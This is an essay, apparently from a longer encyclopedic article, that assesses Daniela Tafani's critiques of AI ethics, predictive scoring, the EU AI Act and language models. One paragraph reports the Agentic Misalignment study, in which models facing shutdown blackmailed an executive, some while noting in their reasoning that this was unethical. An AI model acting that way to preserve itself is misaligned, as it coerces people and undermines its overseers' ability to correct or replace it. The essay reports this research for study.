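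Whether this amounts to regulatory capture is harder to settle. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, a journalistic investigation, reported that the Commission refused to release the experts' declarations of independence because they contained personal data. Metzinger himself, however, called the guidelines "the best in the world on the subject". Tafani did not quote this passage, which Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints. Quintarelli complained that critics ignored the group's other work and that politicians had adopted only a small part of its recommendations. In 2020, two of the group's ethicists also said that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*.

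Tafani told the list that the abuse of ethics to escape regulation was working very well. It did not work for long in Europe, because the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, which prohibits social scoring. The guidelines never became binding, and the group's last major product was a checklist for developers to assess themselves, as the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* page explains. Her article warned against this kind of self-certification.

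Metzinger was also an odd person for Tafani to quote. He objected that the guidelines ignored long-term risks, and the passage she pasted into her message includes that complaint. But her view of superintelligence was much closer to that of Quintarelli and most of the group, who had dismissed it as unrealistic.

### Cargo cults and moral judgement

The article's boldest premise is that AI ethics, "taken seriously", would require AGI. Tafani reasons that a machine able to judge morally would have to understand language, reason logically, tell causes from correlations and have common sense. It would also have to act on its idea of a law, as Kant requires of moral agents, and not just behave in a law-like way. She sets aside consciousness, freedom and empathy and considers only the intelligence required. She concludes that no existing system could judge morally, because only AGI could do so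 and nobody knew how to build it.

She applied this to algorithmic fairness and to value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems follow the values that people intend. Without AGI, she wrote, both were "cargo cult ethics". The physicist Richard Feynman had used the phrase "cargo cult science" in 1974 for research that copies the outward form of science. He described Pacific islanders who had seen planes bring goods during the war and later built runways and a hut with a man wearing wooden headphones, hoping the planes would return.

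Her example was Delphi, a model that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. Users typed in an action, and Delphi, trained on a large collection of people's moral judgements, returned a verdict. It returned approving verdicts for genocide if it made the person happy, and for eating children if the person was really hungry. Adding a pleasant phrase to the end of the sentence was enough to change the verdict, as one would expect of a program that processes words without understanding what they describe.

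Another of Tafani's examples shows that the premise is too strong for fairness. She says that an automatic soap dispenser that does not respond to dark skin is a broken machine that should come off the market. Repairing it does not take AGI. An engineer who fits a better sensor makes the device fairer without giving it any moral judgement, because the engineer does the judging. The same holds for an auditor who finds that a credit model rejects reliable borrowers more often in one group than in another. Tafani can still object that nobody should leave the decision to the model, but on grounds of rights rather than fairness.

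Tafani also wrote that AI systems could not reject even choices that everyone finds repugnant. This stopped being true soon afterwards. Current language models routinely reject Delphi's notorious cases and can explain why the added phrase makes no difference. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to compare advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's column in *The New York Times*. The participants rated the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. Their ratings measure how good the advice seemed, which depends partly on how fluently it was written.

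In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung and colleagues reported a weakness closer to Delphi's. They gave models and people the same dilemmas and varied the wording. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers asked whether to refrain from an act instead of whether to do it. The models were also more likely than people to favour doing nothing where acting would have done more good.

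Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind begin *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026) from the point that a correct answer does not establish how the model reached it. They distinguish giving morally appropriate answers from giving them because of the morally relevant considerations, and they regard the difficulty of telling imitation from reasoning as an open problem for testing. This is a more careful form of Tafani's doubt. She wrote that no machine-learning system would "ever" judge morally, which follows only if machine learning can never lead to AGI.

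Alignment practice has also moved away from the picture she criticised, in which engineers choose values and translate them into computational terms. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI trained models to recall written safety rules and reason about them before answering. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in training and which gives reasons for the values it contains. A model that consults a rule before it answers at least resembles an agent acting on its idea of a law. A Kantian would reply that the model did not give itself the law and could not have set its own ends, but Tafani had put these questions about freedom aside.

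A model that judges ethical questions well does not necessarily behave well either. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues let models from several companies handle email in a fictional firm. Some of the models discovered that an executive planned to shut them down and that he was having an affair, and they often blackmailed him. In some cases they had written in their reasoning that this was unethical. Alignment training therefore has serious gaps, but it also has real effects, so Feynman's cargo cult, in which no planes landed at all, is no longer a good comparison.

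Tafani kept the premise. *L'insostenibilità dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Tafani 2025), slides for a talk in May 2025, still describes all AI systems in use as "narrow", limited to the particular tasks for which people programmed them. "Narrow" was no longer accurate by then, because the same language model could translate a contract, debug a program and discuss a moral dilemma, although it was not AGI.

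Her objections to private power don't depend on this. A company that pays for research into its own products has a conflict of interest whether or not the products work. A defendant may have a right to an accountable human judge even if a model would decide more cases correctly. And as alignment improves, it matters more who decides how models behave, since private companies write the documents that shape the advice their models give to millions of people.

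### Law, conflict and "ethics bashing"

Tafani concludes that the remedy is legislation, and that getting it passed will probably take social conflict. She complains that most researchers propose to improve the data or the algorithm and never consider refusing to build the system. She adds that companies ask the public to trust their good intentions, though nobody would trust a butcher or a baker on that basis. She wants legislators to protect individual rights and to keep opaque statistical software out of decisions that seriously affect people's lives.

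The legal scholar Elettra Bietti had already answered the general charge of ethics washing in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*. She agreed that companies use ethics to avoid regulation, but thought many critics had gone on to dismiss ethics itself, treating moral philosophy as mere public relations. Bietti defends moral philosophy as a way of questioning one's own assumptions, including those about what the law should be. People who want regulation still have to decide what to forbid and why.

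Tafani cites Bietti and does not make the cruder argument that Bietti criticizes. Her case for a ban rests on Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, and she writes that an authentic ethics of AI would be political. Bietti's reply is stronger against Tafani's verdict on the researchers. Tafani calls their work smoke and mirrors largely because of who pays for it and who benefits, but a fairness audit may be sound even when a company has paid for it, and a lawyer may need one to prove that the company broke the law.

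## Law, prediction and corporate power, late 2022 to 2026

In November 2022, a month after her article calling for legislation, Tafani published *Automaticamente illegali* ("Automatically illegal"), a short article recommending a proposal by the legal scholars Frank Pasquale and Gianclaudio Malgieri. They wanted the law to presume that high-risk AI systems are unlawful until their makers prove otherwise.

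### Unlawful until proved otherwise

Under this proposal, before selling a program for screening loan applicants, a company would have to prove that the program is fair and accurate, does not discriminate or manipulate, and has a legitimate purpose and legal basis. At present, applicants usually have to find the fault themselves after being refused. Tafani argues in *L'«etica» come specchietto per le allodole* (2023) that a right to an explanation does not help applicants much, because trade secrets, confidentiality agreements and technical complexity stand in the way. Even a good explanation only describes how the program reached its result, whereas Pasquale and Malgieri want the company to justify using the program at all.

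Tafani favours such a strict rule because she thinks the usual safeguards fail. Many policies require a person to supervise the machine, but nobody can properly check decisions that a program makes so quickly and in such numbers. A supervisor who cannot tell why the program gave an answer also has no basis for correcting that answer. In her view, the supervisor is there to take the blame. She also denies that AI leaves a gap in the law of responsibility. Following the jurist Andrea Bertolini, she argues that in law everything is either a person or a thing, and that every existing AI system is a thing and therefore a product. If a company cannot, for technical reasons, make its product lawful, it should not sell it.

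Regulators already place the burden of proof on the makers of new medicines, so the presumption would have precedents. The standard of proof is harder to settle. Much of the argument about prediction depends on whether an "inaccurate" program is one that makes mistakes or one that makes more of them than the official who would otherwise decide, and Tafani does not say which she means.

### Shortcuts and fallacies

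In the 2023 essay, whose title means roughly "'Ethics' as a decoy", Tafani repeats the charge of ethics washing and explains why machine learning can be both successful and unreliable. She borrows the explanation from the computer scientist Nello Cristianini, who describes three shortcuts. Developers replaced causal models with correlations, carefully prepared data with whatever they could take in bulk, and relevant variables with cheaper substitutes such as users' clicks. Tafani grants that these shortcuts brought rapid progress in tasks such as recognising faces and generating text. But they also produced programs that react to things unrelated to the question.

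In slides from July 2023, *Etica dell'intelligenza artificiale e cattura culturale*, Tafani listed two fallacies that keep people believing in AI. She added a third in *Etica*, her September slides for the Italian Christian workers' association ACLI. The "fallacy of AI functionality", a term from the computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, is to assume that a system does what its seller claims and ask only whether it does so fairly. Another is to treat examples from the future or science fiction as if they described existing products. The "first step" fallacy is to regard an early success as the start of a continuous path to human intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted his brother Stuart, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

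The functionality fallacy is a useful warning to anyone buying software. The first-step fallacy is less useful for predicting what will happen, because it shows only that early success does not guarantee further success. People who expected in 2019 that larger language models would be much more capable were correctly extrapolating from a first step.

### Predicting what one person will do

Tafani takes the term "predictive optimisation" from *Against Predictive Optimization* (Angelina Wang and colleagues, 2022). It means using machine learning to predict what individuals will do and making decisions about them based on those predictions. One of her examples is the Overdose Risk Score, an American program that estimates how likely a patient is to overdose on opioids by comparing her records with patterns in earlier patients' records. A doctor may consult the score before prescribing. Because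 vets usually write prescriptions in the owner's name, a woman whose dogs need opioids can look as if she is collecting the drugs for herself, and a doctor may refuse to prescribe painkillers she needs.

The company could fix this error by leaving out veterinary prescriptions, but Tafani argues that other errors will take its place, because the method uses any correlation, relevant or not. She also mentions borrowers who pay more interest because they buy the same brand of beer as people who defaulted, and job applicants who lose marks because the video shows a white wall behind them instead of a bookcase.

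In *Predictive Optimisation Systems Do Not Work, and They Infringe Rights*, a short article for a law journal, Tafani (2023) wrote that no science supports such predictions about individuals, and again compared them with astrology. She added that the predictions can be self-fulfilling. If skin colour predicts who will be stopped by the police, and officers use the prediction to choose whom to stop, the next data will confirm it. She also called the systems "automatically discriminatory" because they treat each person as a member of a group.

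The point about self-fulfilling predictions fits policing better than lending. An applicant who is refused a loan cannot default on it, so nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. The claim about discrimination is too broad, because laws group people too, for example by setting a minimum age for driving. European law allows grouping in general, but forbids distinctions based on characteristics such as sex or ethnic origin, and neutral rules that put such groups at a disadvantage without good reason.

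In *Do AI Systems Have Politics?*, Tafani (2024) grounded the argument more firmly in political theory. She started from the American political theorist Langdon Winner's argument that some technologies require a particular form of rule, as a ship at sea was said to need one captain and an obedient crew. She argued that predictive optimisation is political in this sense because it treats people as things whose behaviour can be forecast, like milk going sour. In her view, better design cannot change that, so the only real decision is whether to use it.

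Kant's work complicates the objection to predicting people's behaviour. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* he wrote that if we knew a man's way of thinking and every influence on him, we could calculate his future conduct as certainly as an eclipse, and he would still be free. Predicting what someone will do therefore does not by itself treat him as a thing. The wrong must lie in what officials do with the prediction, such as keeping a man in prison because other people with his record reoffended.

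Her argument from legal certainty is stronger. Under the rule of law, people can know in advance what will count against them, but they cannot adjust their conduct to a score that may depend on their choice of beer. If health, religion and shopping habits all feed into such scores, citizens' rights depend on a changing and invisible status. Tafani calls this a dynamic *ancien régime*, an idea she credits to Maria Chiara Pievatolo. She wants courts, schools and banks to use explicit models with variables that people can understand, rather than machine learning. But machine learning can also produce a short table of points for age and previous convictions, which a court could publish. Publishing the table would answer the objection about secrecy, but not the objection to judging one person by the conduct of others.

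### How well the predictions work

The best evidence for Tafani's claim comes from a contest that Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They gave 160 teams thousands of facts about each of some 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes when the child was fifteen, including school grades and eviction. Even the best models were not very accurate and did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables.

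COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, has done little better. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) that it was right about 65 per cent of the time. People recruited online who read a short description of each defendant were about as accurate, and so was a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions.

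But 65 per cent is better than chance, and judges make mistakes too. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020) again compared people with algorithms, under conditions closer to a court's. The algorithms were often more accurate when people had more information to weigh and did not learn after each case whether they had been right.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), studied decisions about whether to release defendants in New York before trial. The researchers calculated that an algorithm could cut failures to appear in court by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 42 per cent fewer people without increasing failures to appear. These results came from simulations, and the researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations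 and Human Discretion*, by Victoria Angelova and colleagues (2023), studied judges who received an algorithm's recommendation and could overrule it. Nine in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it.

So the claim that these systems "do not work" is false if it means that they predict no better than chance or than the people they replace. But they cannot foresee what a particular person will do, and a seller who promises that is misleading the buyer. Wang and colleagues, on whom Tafani relies for the technical case, argue more carefully that developers should have to show that a system is justified, because accurate predictions may still not lead to good decisions.

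In *Governi privati e intelligenza artificiale* ("Private governments and artificial intelligence"), Tafani (2025) objected that INVALSI, the Italian institute that tests pupils nationally, marks individual pupils as "fragile" based on test scores whose calculation is not transparent. INVALSI also asks children of ten or eleven whether they have a room to study in and whether they expect always to have enough money to live on. She wrote that using such data to predict who will leave school early would automate segregation by class.

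In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Juan Perdomo and colleagues evaluated an American system of this kind over nearly a decade. It ranked pupils accurately by their risk of dropping out, contrary to Tafani's general claim, but the researchers could not rule out that it had not raised graduation rates. They also argued that schools could direct help just as efficiently by looking at pupils' schools and districts, without scoring individual pupils. This supports Tafani's political conclusion better than the comparison with astrology does.

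### What the AI Act bans

Tafani wants to ban predictive optimisation wherever it seriously affects people's lives. Her proposal goes further than that of Pasquale and Malgieri, who would presume a system unlawful but let the company rebut that presumption. If the systems violate rights by their nature, no evidence from the company could make them lawful.

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI to assess people and allows others. Since February 2025 it has prohibited social scoring, most systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, and programs that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime, and the ban does not cover forecasts of where crimes will happen.

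The Act permits many other uses that Tafani opposes, including those in hiring, school admissions, credit and welfare. It classes them as high-risk and requires suppliers to control their data, document the system and allow for human supervision. Before selling a system, suppliers must assess whether it meets these requirements. This resembles the reversed burden of proof that she recommended in 2022, except that for most of these uses the supplier does the assessment itself. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for these uses to December 2027 at the latest.

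In 2023 Tafani welcomed a draft clause requiring an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, but wondered whether it would survive lobbying. The clause survived in a narrower form that covers mainly public services, credit and some insurance, but by then she was no longer satisfied with it. She compared such assessments to asking whether a despot is kind, when his subjects are unfree either way. Citing the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, she also objected that the assessments focus on harm, although someone can violate a right without causing harm, for example by secretly reading another person's letters.

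This is a fair criticism of the clause, but Tafani goes too far when she says the Act requires "only" an assessment and lets companies violate rights with impunity if they foresee no harm. European data protection law still applies, and it restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

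### The wolf and the sorcerer's apprentice

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, partly because people might lose control of them. Tafani (2023), writing to the Nexa Center's mailing list in April, replied that stories about losing control make people think of Mickey Mouse as the sorcerer's apprentice, who calls up a force he cannot stop. She thought the real situation was closer to the Big Bad Wolf luring the little pigs to eat them. Her example was Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, which unlocked some topics only for users who returned several times a day. Italy's data protection authority had acted against Replika, and she thought it had stopped a swindle more than the progress of science.

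Her essay of that May has the same contrast in its title, *Sistemi fuori controllo o prodotti fuorilegge?* ("Systems out of control or outlaw products?"). She later cited it for the claim that companies had sold dangerous products that did not work and broken existing laws while pretending that none applied. In *Le Big Tech e il racconto dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2024), she similarly criticised the idea that technology is unstoppable, arguing that people who say AI is "here to stay", or that someone else will build it if we don't, hide the choices of those who build it.

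By 2025 Tafani was arguing that white billionaires promote the subjects of superintelligence and human extinction so that governments will entrust AI to the largest companies. She quoted the writer Ted Chiang on Elon Musk's example of an AI that is assigned to pick strawberries and covers the earth with strawberry fields. Chiang observed that this machine behaves like a technology start-up, which grows regardless of the consequences until it has a monopoly. Tafani concluded that the misalignment that matters is between the interests of these monopolies and the public interest.

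The comparison is clever, but it supports the worry as much as it undermines it. If companies already pursue a narrow goal at other people's expense, a capable machine with a badly chosen goal might do the same. The warnings also did not come only from billionaires. Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher, signed the 2023 letter, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, which would have been odd if such fears served only to protect them.

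### Kings of commerce

*Governi privati* is mainly about monopoly. Tafani cites John Sherman, who told the US Senate in 1890 that a people unwilling to endure a king should not endure an "autocrat of trade". She also cites the lawyer Louis Brandeis, who thought a company could be too large for a free country even if it behaved well. Law creates corporations, so breaking them up does not disturb a natural order. From the 1970s, however, American courts asked mainly whether a monopoly had raised prices and neglected its power.

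She sees feudal features in the result. Someone who buys a "smart" device owns the case but has only a licence for the software. One maker of garage-door openers made customers use an app that showed advertisements before it opened the door. Tafani borrows the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's term "private government" for the rule of employers over workers, and she fears that states are adopting the same model. She writes that corporations are the only artificial agents that exist, and she proposes antitrust law as the remedy.

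This improves on her earlier work because it explains why good behaviour by a company would not satisfy her. But antitrust law would not apply to her main Italian example, since INVALSI is a public body. She also overstates the companies' hold when she says that only technology monopolies built on mass surveillance have the resources to build machine-learning systems. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released a strong language model that anyone could download. However, leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic depend heavily on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computing power, which gives those three companies the kind of control over a bottleneck that worried Brandeis.

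### Machines for writing probable sentences

In February 2024 Tafani announced *A chi servono i generatori di linguaggio* ("Whom language generators serve"), an article for the journal *Alternative per il socialismo*. She developed the subject that October in *Omini di burro. Scuole e università al Paese dei Balocchi dell'IA generativa*. The title comes from *Pinocchio*, in which a little man as soft as butter drives boys to a land without schools, where they turn into donkeys.

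Tafani explains that someone who asks a chatbot who wrote *The Betrothed* is really asking which words are most likely to follow that question, given the training texts and the answers that human raters preferred. The program has no access to facts and produces false answers in the same way as true ones, so a false answer is not a malfunction. Such text is useful to swindlers and propagandists, who need only plausibility, and for documents that nobody wants to write or read. She also wrote that language models do not reason, cannot abstract or generalise, and cannot correct themselves.

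To support the claim about reasoning, she cited *GSM-Symbolic*, a paper that Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple had posted days earlier. They added an irrelevant remark to school arithmetic problems, and the models' scores fell by up to 65 per cent. But the score of OpenAI's o1-preview, released that September, fell much less. OpenAI had rewarded successful reasoning to train it to work through a problem before answering. Developers have since applied this method widely in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Her description of a program that only looks for words people would approve of was therefore already going out of date when she wrote it.

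In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Language models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had left open, and they routinely write programs, run them and fix the errors. They reason and correct themselves in any testable sense. The claim that they don't understand what they are doing is a philosophical one, and users can no longer predict from it what the models will fail at.

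Tafani still held this view in October 2025, when she gave a talk to librarians in Genoa, *Who are the machines that write probable sentences for?* She said that generative AI could not reliably perform any significantly profitable or legal function (Tafani, 2025), though many programmers were by then using it every day. Her examples of harm were better founded. Lawyers had cited cases that did not exist, and a man who wanted to give up salt had taken sodium bromide for months on a chatbot's advice and ended up in a psychiatric ward. Models still produce invented sources, and users who have learned to trust them are less likely to check.

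In the same talk she argued that companies want people to lose skills, because users who can no longer write or calculate will depend on their products. The evidence on learning is more mixed. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it than pupils who had not used one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The chatbot's design therefore matters more than Tafani allows, though a company that profits from frequent use may not choose the design that teaches best.

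### Teaching and public work

Tafani teaches at Pisa and Bologna Business School and also gives talks outside universities. She has spoken to ACLI and to the Centro per la Riforma dello Stato, a left-wing research centre in Rome. At the Centro in February 2024, she contrasted older AI systems, which can give the logical steps behind a decision, with statistical ones, which cannot. She gave her May 2025 talk on the unsustainability of AI at a mutual aid society in Florence.

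The Nexa Center lists Tafani as a member of the Italian Society for the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, so she has not left the field whose funding she attacks. She also sits on the board of AISA, the Italian association for open science, and puts many of her articles and slides online under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt them.
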